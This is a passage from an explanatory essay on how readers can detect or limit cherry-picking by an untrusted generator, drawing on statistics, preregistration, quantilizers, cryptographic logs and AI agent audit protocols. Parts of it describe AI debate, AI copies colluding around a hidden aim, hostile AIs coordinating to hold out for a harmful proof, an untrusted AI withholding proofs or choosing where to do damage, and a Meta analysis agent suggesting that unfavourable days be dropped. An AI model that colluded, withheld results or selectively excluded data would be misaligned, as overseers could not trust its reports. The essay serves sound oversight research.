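With exponential noise, which has a sharp lower limit and a long upper tail, the highest of ten results has a standard deviation about 24% larger than that of a single result, and selection harms the reader. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two cases. Picking the highest of k results adds ln k to the result and leaves the shape of the noise unchanged, so a reader who knows k neither gains nor loses.

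The exact condition uses F(x), the probability that the noise is below x. A larger k always helps the reader if ln(−ln F) is concave (its graph bends downwards), as it is for normal and logistic noise, and always harms the reader if it is convex, as it is for exponential noise. Roughly, selection helps when the upper tail is thinner than Gumbel's, because the top results then lie close together.

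When noise is normal and the sender reports only the highest result from k attempts, a reader can learn the true effect exactly as k grows without limit. Convergence is very slow. At k = 1,000, the highest result still has a standard deviation of about 0.35σ, which makes it about as precise as the average of eight random results. When noise is logistic, selection still helps the reader but never reveals the exact effect, however large k becomes.

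These findings differ from the odds example, where selection destroyed nearly all the value of a supporting analysis, because each analysis there gave only a yes or a no. The best of ten such answers is almost always a yes, whereas the highest of ten measured effects still depends on the size of the true effect. A reader who expects selection should therefore ask how large an effect was instead of whether it was significant.

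When noise is normally distributed, a reader gains from seeing the highest of a known number of results but loses from seeing only results above a fixed cutoff. Journals that reject every non-significant finding are closer to using a fixed cutoff.

Some institutions deliberately let the sender choose. In the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a reader can do better by accepting only one result than by letting the sender submit everything. If searching takes the sender little effort and the noise is normally distributed, the sender will search a lot to find a high result, and the reader learns from that result without having to read the rest.

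The model assumes that the sender draws results from a known distribution and that all the results measure the same thing. It therefore doesn't cover a generator that builds results to order, or a company that studies blood pressure instead of survival.

Readers rarely know k, the number of results the sender chose from. In the 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about k makes the reader strictly worse off. With normal noise and an equal chance that k is one or two, a reader who leans towards rejection still does better with the selected result than with a random one. Uncertainty about k can make a very high result suspicious, because it suggests that the sender searched a lot. A sender who anticipates this might show a slightly less impressive result.

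Even readers who don't expect selection sometimes gain from it. If the noise is normally distributed and the reader starts out strongly inclined to reject, the sender's selection prevents wrong rejections more often than it causes wrong acceptances, although a reader that sceptical is not really naive.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares three kinds of manipulation in drug trials with yes-or-no results. When wrongly accepting a drug is very harmful, the reader is worse off if researchers pick the most promising patients to study or report only their best result. The reader is better off if researchers put the healthier patients in the treatment group, as long as the reader knows, because this assignment makes the difference between the groups less noisy.

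Unlike the readers described so far, real readers may not make perfect allowances for what the sender does. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023), a laboratory experiment based on the 2017 model, gave researchers private information about one of two sites and let them choose where to run a trial. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators did not. In theory, such manipulation can backfire on the researcher because the evaluator becomes more sceptical. In the experiment, researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate. One likely explanation is that people discount selected evidence too little.

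A sender who faces properly sceptical readers may want to give up choosing which result to present. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer picks one of several policies, and a responder accepts or rejects it but has limited ability to tell good policies from harmful ones. If that ability is low enough, both prefer that the proposer pick at random. The proposer would also benefit from committing not to learn what the policies do. Alternatively, it could teach the responder to judge them better.

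### Rivals who show what the sender left out

A reader who can't find the missing results might pay someone else to look. Rival sellers look for free when their own product is better. Grossman notes that in a market anyone can enter, good sellers will disclose their quality so that buyers don't mistake them for bad ones.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts extended the 1981 argument to several informed parties in 1986. They showed that the reader will reach the right decision if, whenever the reader is about to make a wrong one, at least one party who knows the facts would prefer the right decision and can prove the missing facts. This holds even if the reader takes every report at face value and doesn't know what is missing.

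AI debate applies a similar idea. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. If one shows a regression in which immigration reduces support for welfare, the other earns its reward by showing an equally sound regression in which it doesn't.

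The format of the exchange makes a large difference to what a reader can infer. Suppose the company with ten analyses shows one, and a rival with access to all ten shows one in reply. The reader will see one supporting and one opposing analysis 89% of the time if the claim is true and 97% of the time if it is false, so the reader learns almost nothing. If the two can keep replying until neither has anything to add, the reader sees all ten. Eight supporting analyses and two opposing ones would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 209, while three supporting and seven opposing would divide them by about 340.

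A reader with time for only one analysis can let the two sides strike results instead of adding them, much as American lawyers on each side remove potential jurors. Suppose there are eleven analyses and each side strikes five. The remaining one supports the claim only if at least six of the eleven do, so it multiplies the odds by about 12.6. A random pick would take the reader just as long and multiply the odds by only 2.67.

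Competition won't bring out a withheld result if the competitors all want it hidden. Two companies that sell similar drugs both lose if a trial shows that this type of drug is dangerous, so neither will mention the trial. Two copies of one AI system might share an aim that neither reveals, and rewarding one for contradicting the other won't help if both care more about that aim than about the reward.

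Relying on a rival to reveal an omitted result also fails if the rival can't find it. Anyone can reanalyze a public survey, but a competitor can't reanalyze a trial if the company keeps the records private. Even when everyone has access to the valid set, searching it may take too much work. If one bridge design in a million is much cheaper to maintain, a rival who generates 1,000 designs has only a 0.1% chance of finding one. A contractor that deliberately built an expensive bridge had an easier task because it didn't need to find the cheap design. Two AI systems with the same training may also overlook the same alternatives.

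The rival also generates results and will present those that suit its own case. A reader who sees only the two extremes could miss a moderate analysis that both sides withheld because it suited neither.

Di Tillio and colleagues trace randomised experiments back to contests of this kind. In a text published in 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who bled their patients to a trial on 200 or 500 sick people. Each side would stake 300 florins, treat half of the patients and count the funerals. Both sides would have wanted the healthier patients, so van Helmont proposed to divide them by lot.

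## Taking the choice away from the generator

Readers can limit a generator's choice by drawing lots, as van Helmont proposed. They can also say in advance which valid result they will accept, make the generator commit to a method before it receives the data, or add requirements until the remaining differences no longer matter.

### Accepting only the shortest answer

A reader could accept only the shortest valid proof of a theorem, breaking ties by taking the first in dictionary order. Computers store proofs as strings of 0s and 1s, so exactly one valid proof fits this rule, and a generator that follows it has no choice about which proof to present.

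Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a way to find this canonical answer using only yes-or-no questions. The generator sends its proofs to a filter, which checks them and tells the reader only whether a valid one arrived. The reader asks for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until the filter reports a yes. Real proofs are much longer, but suppose this happens at four bits. The reader then asks:

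- Is there a four-bit proof that starts with 0? No, so it starts with 1.
- Is there one that starts with 10? Yes.
- Is there one that starts with 100? No, so it starts with 101.
- Is 1010 a proof? Yes.

The reader now has the whole proof, and the generator never sent the reader a message of its own.

A faster method works for long proofs. Christiano says it would need about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits. The reader uses about 40 of them to find the length, by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The reader then adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. If 1,000 proofs are valid, ten constraints leave about one. Finding the right number of constraints takes about 40 more questions, and the filter can then let the one remaining proof through. The reader gets a random valid proof instead of the first in dictionary order.

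Both methods fail if the generator withholds valid proofs. A "yes" always has a proof behind it, but a "no" shows only that the generator sent nothing valid. A generator can therefore steer the reader to one particular long proof by sending it whenever it fits the question and otherwise sending nothing. The reader sees the same answers that an honest generator would have given if that proof were the shortest. Christiano's 2010 proposal was to put each question to a different hostile AI and destroy any that failed to produce a proof. He later noted that "This scheme doesn't work at all", after commenters argued that the AIs could coordinate to hold out for a harmful proof.

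Sometimes the reader can check that no smaller or shorter answer exists. Someone who asks for the smallest prime above 1,000 and gets 1,009 only has to test the eight numbers in between. But confirming that a 70-bit proof is the shortest would mean ruling out more than a billion trillion shorter strings, and even a one-page proof takes thousands of bits.

Requiring the generator to prove that its answer is the shortest would exclude honest generators too. When a commenter suggested this requirement, Christiano replied that a hundred smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a hundred years, but that he very much doubted they could prove their proof was the shortest.

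In principle, a generator with unlimited computing power could convince a reader with an ordinary computer that no shorter proof exists. The theorem IP = PSPACE implies that it could do this by answering a series of random questions, which a false claim would almost certainly fail. This is little help in practice, because the generator would have to do an enormous amount of computation.

A more practical safeguard is to publish the proof and let anyone submit a shorter one. A shorter proof refutes the generator's claim that its own is the shortest, although it doesn't show whether the generator withheld the shorter proof or failed to find it.

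The reader also has to define "shortest" before the generator starts, specifying the proof's language and which earlier theorems it may cite. The elliptic curve standards showed that a word like "smallest" can leave many options open. A canonical answer can still be harmful. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case a cure that nobody picked probably would too.

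### Drawing at random

The city that needs a footbridge could ask its contractor for all 1,000 designs and pick one at random. If the designs are a fair sample, the chance of getting the one-in-a-thousand joint that only the contractor can repair falls from 63% to 0.1%. The contractor's expected maintenance income falls to the average, but the city can no longer choose a design for its quality.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, devised a compromise called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. For the city, the trusted distribution could be the designs honest engineers would produce, and the score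 could be durability.

Let γ(r) be the probability that an honest engineer produces design r, and let c(r) be the harm it does, which is never below zero. Nobody needs to be able to measure c. Drawing from the top fraction q makes each design in that fraction 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. The new probability P(r) is therefore at most γ(r)/q for every design, so

Σ P(r)c(r) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(r)c(r).

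Expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from an honest engineer's design. If honest engineers use the troublesome joint in one design in a thousand, a draw from the top 10% will include it at most 1% of the time. Smaller fractions give better scores but weaker protection. For a normally distributed score, the trade-off is as follows:

| Share of designs in the draw | Average score above the mean | Limit on expected harm |
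|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 times |
| Top 10% | 1.75σ | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 2.67σ | 100 times |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37σ | 1,000 times |

Best-of-N selection limits harm in a similar way, because it makes no design more than N times as likely. But with the same limit on harm, the best of ten designs averages 1.54σ above the mean, while a random draw from the top 10% averages 1.75σ. MIRI reports that quantilizing, which is this kind of random draw, is optimal among rules that limit harm this way.

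The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may leave some failures out of a score, but should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. But if honest engineers overlook a flaw that appears in a fifth of their designs, every design in the top 10% by score could have it.

Repeated draws also weaken the protection, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a city builds ten bridges, and disaster follows only if all ten share a weak joint that one honest design in a hundred has. If the designs are honest and independent, the chance of disaster is one in 10²⁰. If each design is drawn from the top 10% instead, each bridge could have the weak joint with probability 1/10, and the chance of disaster could be as much as one in 10¹⁰. That is ten billion times higher, even though the risk of a weak joint in each bridge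 is only ten times higher.

A random draw doesn't help if the generator filled the pool. If all 1,000 of the contractor's designs have the special joint, the city will get it whichever design it draws. Quantilizing can make things worse. Suppose honest engineers supply 900 designs, and the contractor adds 100 built to score highest on durability. A draw from the whole pool picks one of the contractor's designs 10% of the time, while a draw from the top 10% always does.

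The AI agents that analysed immigration data had a milder form of this problem. By the last round, the models they fitted were already biased, on average, towards the agents' assigned beliefs, so picking one at random would have removed only the extra bias added by their final selection.

Random constraints can help because the reader applies them to all the designs the generator can make, not just those it has already supplied. But a contractor with a million designs that have its special joint would still have about 1,000 left after ten constraints. Enough constraints could rule out every design, and the contractor could then truthfully say that it had found none that were suitable. It could also say this falsely if some designs remained but didn't suit it.

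### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. This prevents them from choosing an analysis because of its result, at least if they keep to the plan and readers check the paper against it.

Registered Reports go further by having a journal review the plan and decide whether to publish the study before any data exist, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains. If the researchers follow the plan, the journal must publish the result however it turns out. They may add exploratory analyses, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with an editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

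In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. They suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both in Registered Reports could plausibly explain part of the gap.

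Researchers chose the format themselves, which might bias the comparison. Someone who expects a striking success might prefer an ordinary journal, while someone who doubts a famous finding might choose a Registered Report because it guarantees publication even if the test fails. The two groups of papers would then have different rates of positive results even if nobody reported selectively. The way the team found the ordinary papers might also affect the comparison. According to *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier account of the same project, they searched for papers that used phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and drew a random sample.

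*Registered reports* partly answers this objection by comparing papers within one parapsychology journal. Of 131 tests in the journal's Registered Reports, 8.4% were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in its other papers. If nobody has psychic powers, about 5% should be significant by chance. The rate in the Registered Reports is compatible with that, but the rate in the other papers is far too high. The gap didn't seem to depend on which supposed power the researchers studied, but more careful researchers may still have preferred the stricter format.

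Preregistration seems to make less difference when journals don't always commit to publishing the study. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) cites two comparisons that mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. One found positive results in 64% of these studies and 79% of others, and the other found 48% and 66%. *NSF Science of Science Proposal Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (Nosek, 2022) proposed a randomized trial, which could separate the effect of the Registered Reports format from the effect of who chooses it.

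None of these studies involved a generator that tried to deceive. Such a generator can run many analyses in private, pick a favorable one, and then register it as the plan. This is hard to do in a drug trial with real patients, but very easy in experiments on AI systems.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how many ways a single experiment can be specified. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people who have just seen a number to give estimates closer to it. She used nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for unusual answers, which make 2,430 specifications, or about 11 bits of choice.

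A score of zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring or none, and defend either specification. The researcher could also pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring.

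She proposes that researchers register the exact version of each model, the full prompt, the rules for excluding answers and the statistical test. If they plan to compare several models, they must list them all and report every result. The plan can allow for surprises, as long as researchers specify in advance how they will respond. For example, they could commit to using harder questions if a pilot study shows accuracy above 90%.

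Vaccaro also discusses an objection from John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. At that price, running all 2,430 specifications one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. She replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can so easily search through specifications. But a dishonest researcher can just as easily finish the search before registering. Her template asks researchers to disclose pilot tests and confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but she accepts that dishonest ones can lie.

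In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) points out that when analysts doing ordinary data analysis try one model after another by chatting with an AI, the process leaves no record unless they deliberately keep one. She wants them to state in advance what result would count against their claim, and to check that the data suit the method. But she warns that an analyst can ask an AI whether the data are suitable and get a confident yes, so commitments made in advance still need adversarial review and mechanical checks.

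Preregistration works against an untrusted generator only if someone else controls the data. A regulator could keep the trial data until the company has filed its plan, or collect new data afterwards. Neither measure stops a company from planning to study blood pressure instead of survival. A company could also get away with filing ten plans and publishing one study, unless somebody checks the registry.

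### Tightening the requirements

Sometimes the reader can let the generator choose and still make the choice harmless. If the city accepts only bridges whose yearly maintenance will cost between £40,000 and £50,000, the contractor's choice of design can't raise that yearly cost by more than £10,000, whether the contractor has ten designs or a trillion, and even if it creates one specifically to raise the cost. But the city needs a requirement like this for every property that matters, including those it hasn't thought of.

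A theorem in *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that random tests can sometimes replace such a list. Suppose a hospital wants an untrusted AI to supply a program that sorts n-bit patient records into urgent and not urgent, as a trusted doctor would. The theorem assumes that some program with a description of n² bits matches the doctor's judgement exactly. The hospital asks the doctor to judge n³ random records, and considers only programs that match the doctor's answers on all of them.

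A program that disagrees with the doctor on at least 1/n of all records will pass all n³ tests with probability at most (1 − 1/n)^(n³), or about e^(−n²). There are at most 2^(n²) programs to worry about, so the chance that any program this bad passes is at most about

2^(n²) × e^(−n²) = (2/e)^(n²).

For n = 100, this is less than one in 10^1,300. Almost certainly, then, every program that passes agrees with the doctor on more than 99% of records. The AI may have thousands of bits of choice among these programs, but its choice can barely change the overall accuracy.

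The remaining differences don't matter if the harm depends on how many records the program gets wrong, future records resemble the random ones, and the doctor's judgement fits a fairly short description. If a single mistake could be disastrous, the guarantee is much weaker, because the AI can choose which records fall in the remaining 1%.

The post tries to cover that case too. It calls a class of programs "verifiably acceptable" if the hospital can meet two conditions with a probability above 98%. The hospital must flag the disastrous record if the AI's program gets it wrong, and it must flag at most 1% of all records if the AI was honest and its program matches the doctor. The hospital flags a record unless more than 99% of the passing programs agree with the AI's program about it. The AI must prove how many agree through the kind of questioning that IP = PSPACE allows.

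The proof works only if the disastrous record is random. An AI that could choose the record would look for one on which nearly all the passing programs are wrong, and the hospital wouldn't flag it. *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* lists this as an unsolved problem, so the theorem doesn't yet give a sufficient condition for safety against a generator that can choose where to do damage.

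Another way to tighten a request is to ask a question with only one correct answer. When a railway asks for a distance within which a train will stop, there are many valid answers. If it asks for the probability that the train stops within 850 metres, only one answer is correct once somebody has fixed the evidence and the starting assumptions.

Questions like this suit the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, a non-agentic system that would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. To the extent that the case for such a system depends on each question having only one correct answer, it is much stronger for predictions than for designs or proofs. The railway would also need a way to check the probability. If the AI can only estimate it, a range of estimates may look reasonable, and the AI could choose among them.

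### What the methods cost

Taking the choice away from the generator usually loses some quality. A rule that picks the bridge design with the shortest computer file is unlikely to pick the best bridge. A proof drawn at random will probably be long and full of pointless steps, because far more such proofs exist than short ones. Quantilizing, which draws at random from only the top-ranked results, reduces the loss. If durability is normally distributed, a draw from the top 1% of 1,000 designs is on average about 0.6 standard deviations less durable than the best one.

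Tighter requirements can improve quality by forcing the generator to deliver things the reader wants. They can also exclude good designs that whoever wrote the requirements didn't foresee. For example, a city that specifies the type of joint a bridge must have rules out bridges that need no joints.

Critics of preregistration worry that it will prevent discoveries, because important findings often come from unplanned exploration. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore and report what they find if they label it exploratory. She also recommends confirming the finding, where warranted, in a separate preregistered study, which takes extra work but gives readers more reason to believe it.

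There is some evidence that Registered Reports don't reduce creativity much. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the two formats about equally for novelty and creativity, but rated Registered Reports much higher for rigour. Courtney Soderberg, who co-led the research, called its method the strongest available short of a randomized trial, according to Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor*. But the reviewers saw only published papers, so the study couldn't account for discoveries that were missed because a plan discouraged scientists from looking for them.

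A simple quantilizer that draws from the top 1% needs a few hundred samples, but one that draws from the top millionth needs millions. For long sequences of decisions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and concludes that quantilizing is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization".

The method in the theorem about random tests takes far more work. The AI has to count how many of up to 2^(n²) programs match the doctor's answers, and no known method can do this when n is large. The doctor also has a lot to judge. Even if records are just 100 bits long, there would be a million of them, which would take almost two years without a break at one a minute.

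## Recording every attempt

A city that wants to keep letting its contractor choose the bridge design can ask for a record of everything the contractor tried. The city can then see whether the contractor picked from three designs or 1,000, and look at the ones left out.

### What the record has to contain

The record should list every design the contractor's program produced, including those that failed the check. If it listed only valid designs, the contractor could drop an unwelcome one and claim that it had failed. If each design and its check result are on file, the city can rerun the check.

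The order of the designs shows whether the contractor changed direction after seeing early results. The budget, in money or computing time, helps the city tell whether the contractor stopped because the money or time ran out or because it had found a design it liked.

The last item is the reason for the final choice, which is the hardest to check because people can invent reasons afterwards. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an AI agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments on the company's products. One user told the agent that an experiment would become significant without a certain date, and asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". In several sessions the agent itself suggested dropping unfavourable days. A record with only the final justification would make such exclusions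 look legitimate. Meta therefore audits whole sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the results were known, and experiments that users extended after seeing interim results.

A reason is much easier to check if it is a rule the generator stated before starting. If the contractor has promised to present the valid design with the lowest maintenance cost, anyone with the full record can work out which design that is.

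The record also has to be automatic, because people disclose little voluntarily. Ashton cites an analysis of 5.2 million papers in which 70% of journals had policies on disclosing AI use, but only 0.1% of papers published after 2023 disclosed any. Researchers are presumably even less willing to disclose the analyses they discarded.

### Unaltered but incomplete

A generator can use a hash function to prove that it hasn't edited its record. Each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, and the generator publishes the latest hash as it goes. If it later changes entry 40, the hashes of that entry and all later entries will no longer match those it published.

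This protects only what the generator wrote down. If it never made an entry for a design, all the hashes will still match.

*CUSTODES* (Servan-Schreiber, Kraska and colleagues, 2019) mentions a group of financial forecasters who hashed documents containing predictions about stock market bubbles, had a trusted party store the hashes, and released the documents after the predicted dates. Readers could confirm that nobody had changed the predictions. But a dishonest forecaster could hash eight documents, one for each possible sequence of monthly rises and falls over the next three months, and later release only the one that came true. A public list that numbered every hash would show that the forecaster had hashed seven other documents, unless the forecaster had filed them under other names.

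For the record to be complete, the generator must be unable to get a result without making an entry. Someone else must therefore control something the generator needs to get a result.

### Locking up the data

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues designed a system that controls access to the data. They first called it Custodes and renamed it STAR in a later version of the paper.

Suppose a hospital has patient records that researchers want to analyse. It encrypts the records and splits the decryption key among several servers, perhaps at different universities, so that nothing can be decrypted unless every server takes part. The hospital also opens a public log with the number of tests set to zero, and describes the data well enough for researchers to form hypotheses. It might say, for example, that the records include ages from 0 to 110.

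A researcher wants to test whether patients on a drug have lower blood pressure. The result of a common statistical test is usually one number divided by another. Homomorphic encryption allows limited arithmetic on encrypted data, so she can calculate both numbers on her own computer without decrypting anything. Division is impractical with this method, so the servers do it together without seeing the two numbers. They then decrypt the answer and write it to the public log, so the researcher can't learn it in private.

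The hospital has thus committed to one dataset before any test is run. Each test reveals its place in the sequence, which test it was, and the resulting statistic, from which anyone can calculate the p-value. When the researcher publishes a finding, an auditor can look up all the tests that came before it and check whether the finding is still significant after allowing for them.

The allowance works like a gambler's budget. All the researchers who use the dataset share a starting "wealth" W of 0.05. With the settings in the paper's worked example, the next p-value must be below

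0.75W / (1 + 0.75W).

If it is, the wealth grows by 0.0125. If it isn't, the wealth shrinks to a quarter of what it was.

If the researcher with the twenty useless vitamins had used this system, the threshold for her first test would have been 0.036. With each failed test it would have dropped, first to 0.0093, then to 0.0023, and so on. Her p-value of 0.03 for vitamin B6 would have counted if she had tested B6 first, but not if she had tested it after a failure. As long as nothing succeeds, the thresholds add up to less than 0.05 however many tests she runs, so her chance of any false alarm falls from 64% to under 5%.

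This also makes real effects hard to confirm late in the sequence. After four failures, a fifth test needs a p-value below about 0.00015. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used a gentler setting in their simulations, which halves the wealth after each failure. They also point out that a malicious researcher could run useless tests to exhaust everyone else's wealth, so the servers may need to limit how many tests each person can run.

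The tests, some of which used servers on different continents, took between a few seconds and about nine minutes on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The encryption software couldn't yet split a decryption key, so the team simulated that step with a single key.

The log is complete only if at least one server follows the rules and the hospital doesn't secretly help the researcher. The hospital still has the original records, so it could run any number of tests in private. The system would therefore do little to restrain a drug company that collected its own data.

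### Trial registries

Medical trial registries work without cryptography. A company or university enters a trial in a public database, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, and states in advance the main outcome it will measure. Shortly after 2001, many major journals began to require registration as a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

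Registration may have stopped researchers from picking whichever outcome had worked. The best evidence for this is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed close to the old one.

Kaplan and Irvin looked at several other explanations. The share of trials that used placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift toward comparing drugs with effective treatments was probably not the cause. Industry involvement was common after 2000, but it would be expected to push results the other way. A shortage of promising new drugs was also unlikely to be the cause, because nearly all the trials tested treatments researchers had studied before. Better routine care was harder to rule out, since it leaves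 a new treatment less room to improve outcomes. The institute had also become much more involved in designing the trials.

The drop may also reflect a change in what the trials measured. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. It is easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to show that doing so keeps people alive. Because registration and the other changes arrived at about the same time, 55 trials are too few to separate their effects, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop.

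Registering a trial also doesn't ensure that anyone sees its results. US law generally gives sponsors a year from a trial's primary completion date to post the results, whether they are good or bad and whether or not the product is approved (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). According to RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026), the FDA found that 29.6% of the studies very probably required to post results had posted none. On 30 March, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, though some recipients may already have submitted results that were still awaiting quality control.

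The reminders asked for voluntary compliance. Sponsors who don't comply risk a formal notice, fines and prosecution, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the latest formal notices went to two companies in October.

Even so, a registry with many missing results is much better than no registry. A doctor who sees an overdue entry knows that a trial took place and that its sponsor hasn't reported the results. The doctor can be suspicious of that sponsor in particular, which is impossible when nobody knows whether there was a trial.

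### A log for AI agents in economics

AI agents can keep a fairly complete log of their attempts with little extra effort if someone sets up their workspace in advance. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) describes a protocol for this. The researcher writes instructions for the agent, fixes the data and the scoring program, and lets the agent edit only one script. The agent changes the script, runs the scoring program, and keeps the change if the score improves. The log includes every attempt, even those that crash or that the agent abandons. Any attempt to edit another file counts as a failed experiment.

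When the search is over, the researcher scores the chosen script once on data that the agent never had. This score shows whether the script captures a real pattern or only fits the data used in the search.

Shin tried the protocol on combining 23 experts' predictions of economic growth in the euro area, a problem from one of his earlier papers. A simple average of the predictions is notoriously hard to beat. He ran three separate searches on data up to 2016, totalling 661 experiments. He assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches were finished.

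| Search | Experiments | Error on the search data (simple average = 1) | Error on the later data (simple average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three searches seemed to beat the average comfortably, but on later data the second kept only part of its lead and the third did worse than the average. With just 36 quarters of later data, none of the improvements was statistically significant, and Shin treats the significance tests as descriptive.

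Unlike the scores, the log also showed how the agent moved away from the method Shin was studying. Shin had told it not to combine that method with others, but he had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. The agent increasingly followed the second instruction, and the most successful search ended up with a quite different method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected for bias. A reader who saw only the final script might think Shin had set out to test that method.

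Shin reported all three searches. Someone less honest could run the same protocol ten times, score all ten scripts on the later data, and publish the best one with its complete log. That log would be accurate, but readers would not know about the other nine runs. The protocol therefore needs someone else to record how many times the researcher starts it.

### Five solved problems out of how many attempts?

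The number of attempts behind a proof matters a lot for judging how good the prover is, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that an AI model had solved ten open problems, with proofs formalised in Lean. The company put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison (2026) remarked on his blog that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts on other major problems, though the company hasn't disclosed how many. The ten proofs would be the same whether the model had tried 20 problems and solved half of them or tried 500 and solved one in fifty.

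Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a test that counted every failed attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's 68 unsolved conjectures, which are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest. Five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution had to pass comparator, the strictest checker for Lean. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

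The team then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money and different settings. Across all attempts the model solved five of the 68.

| Erdős problem | Completed attempts | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $405 |
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | |

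The five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing. If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest success for each problem, it could have truthfully said that those five runs cost less than $1,600 in total. Of the 192 completed attempts in the table, 14 succeeded, or about 7%.

The budget rule also affected the score. Because OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, the team's software calculated costs at an older model's rates and allowed nearly twice the intended spending. During that run, the model disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the score because it was over the limit. If they had set the limit at $500 after seeing the results, the model would have scored three out of 68, and readers couldn't have objected unless they knew about the original rule.

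Their count leaves out attempts that ended because of technical failures. That is reasonable in an honest test, but an untrusted generator could use the same exception to hide its failures. A full record would include crashed attempts and what went wrong in each.

Repeated attempts also gave the team several proofs to choose from. After a first look, they thought the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments and the four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. Someone who ran the model repeatedly and kept the failures and duplicates private could decide which argument mathematicians saw first.

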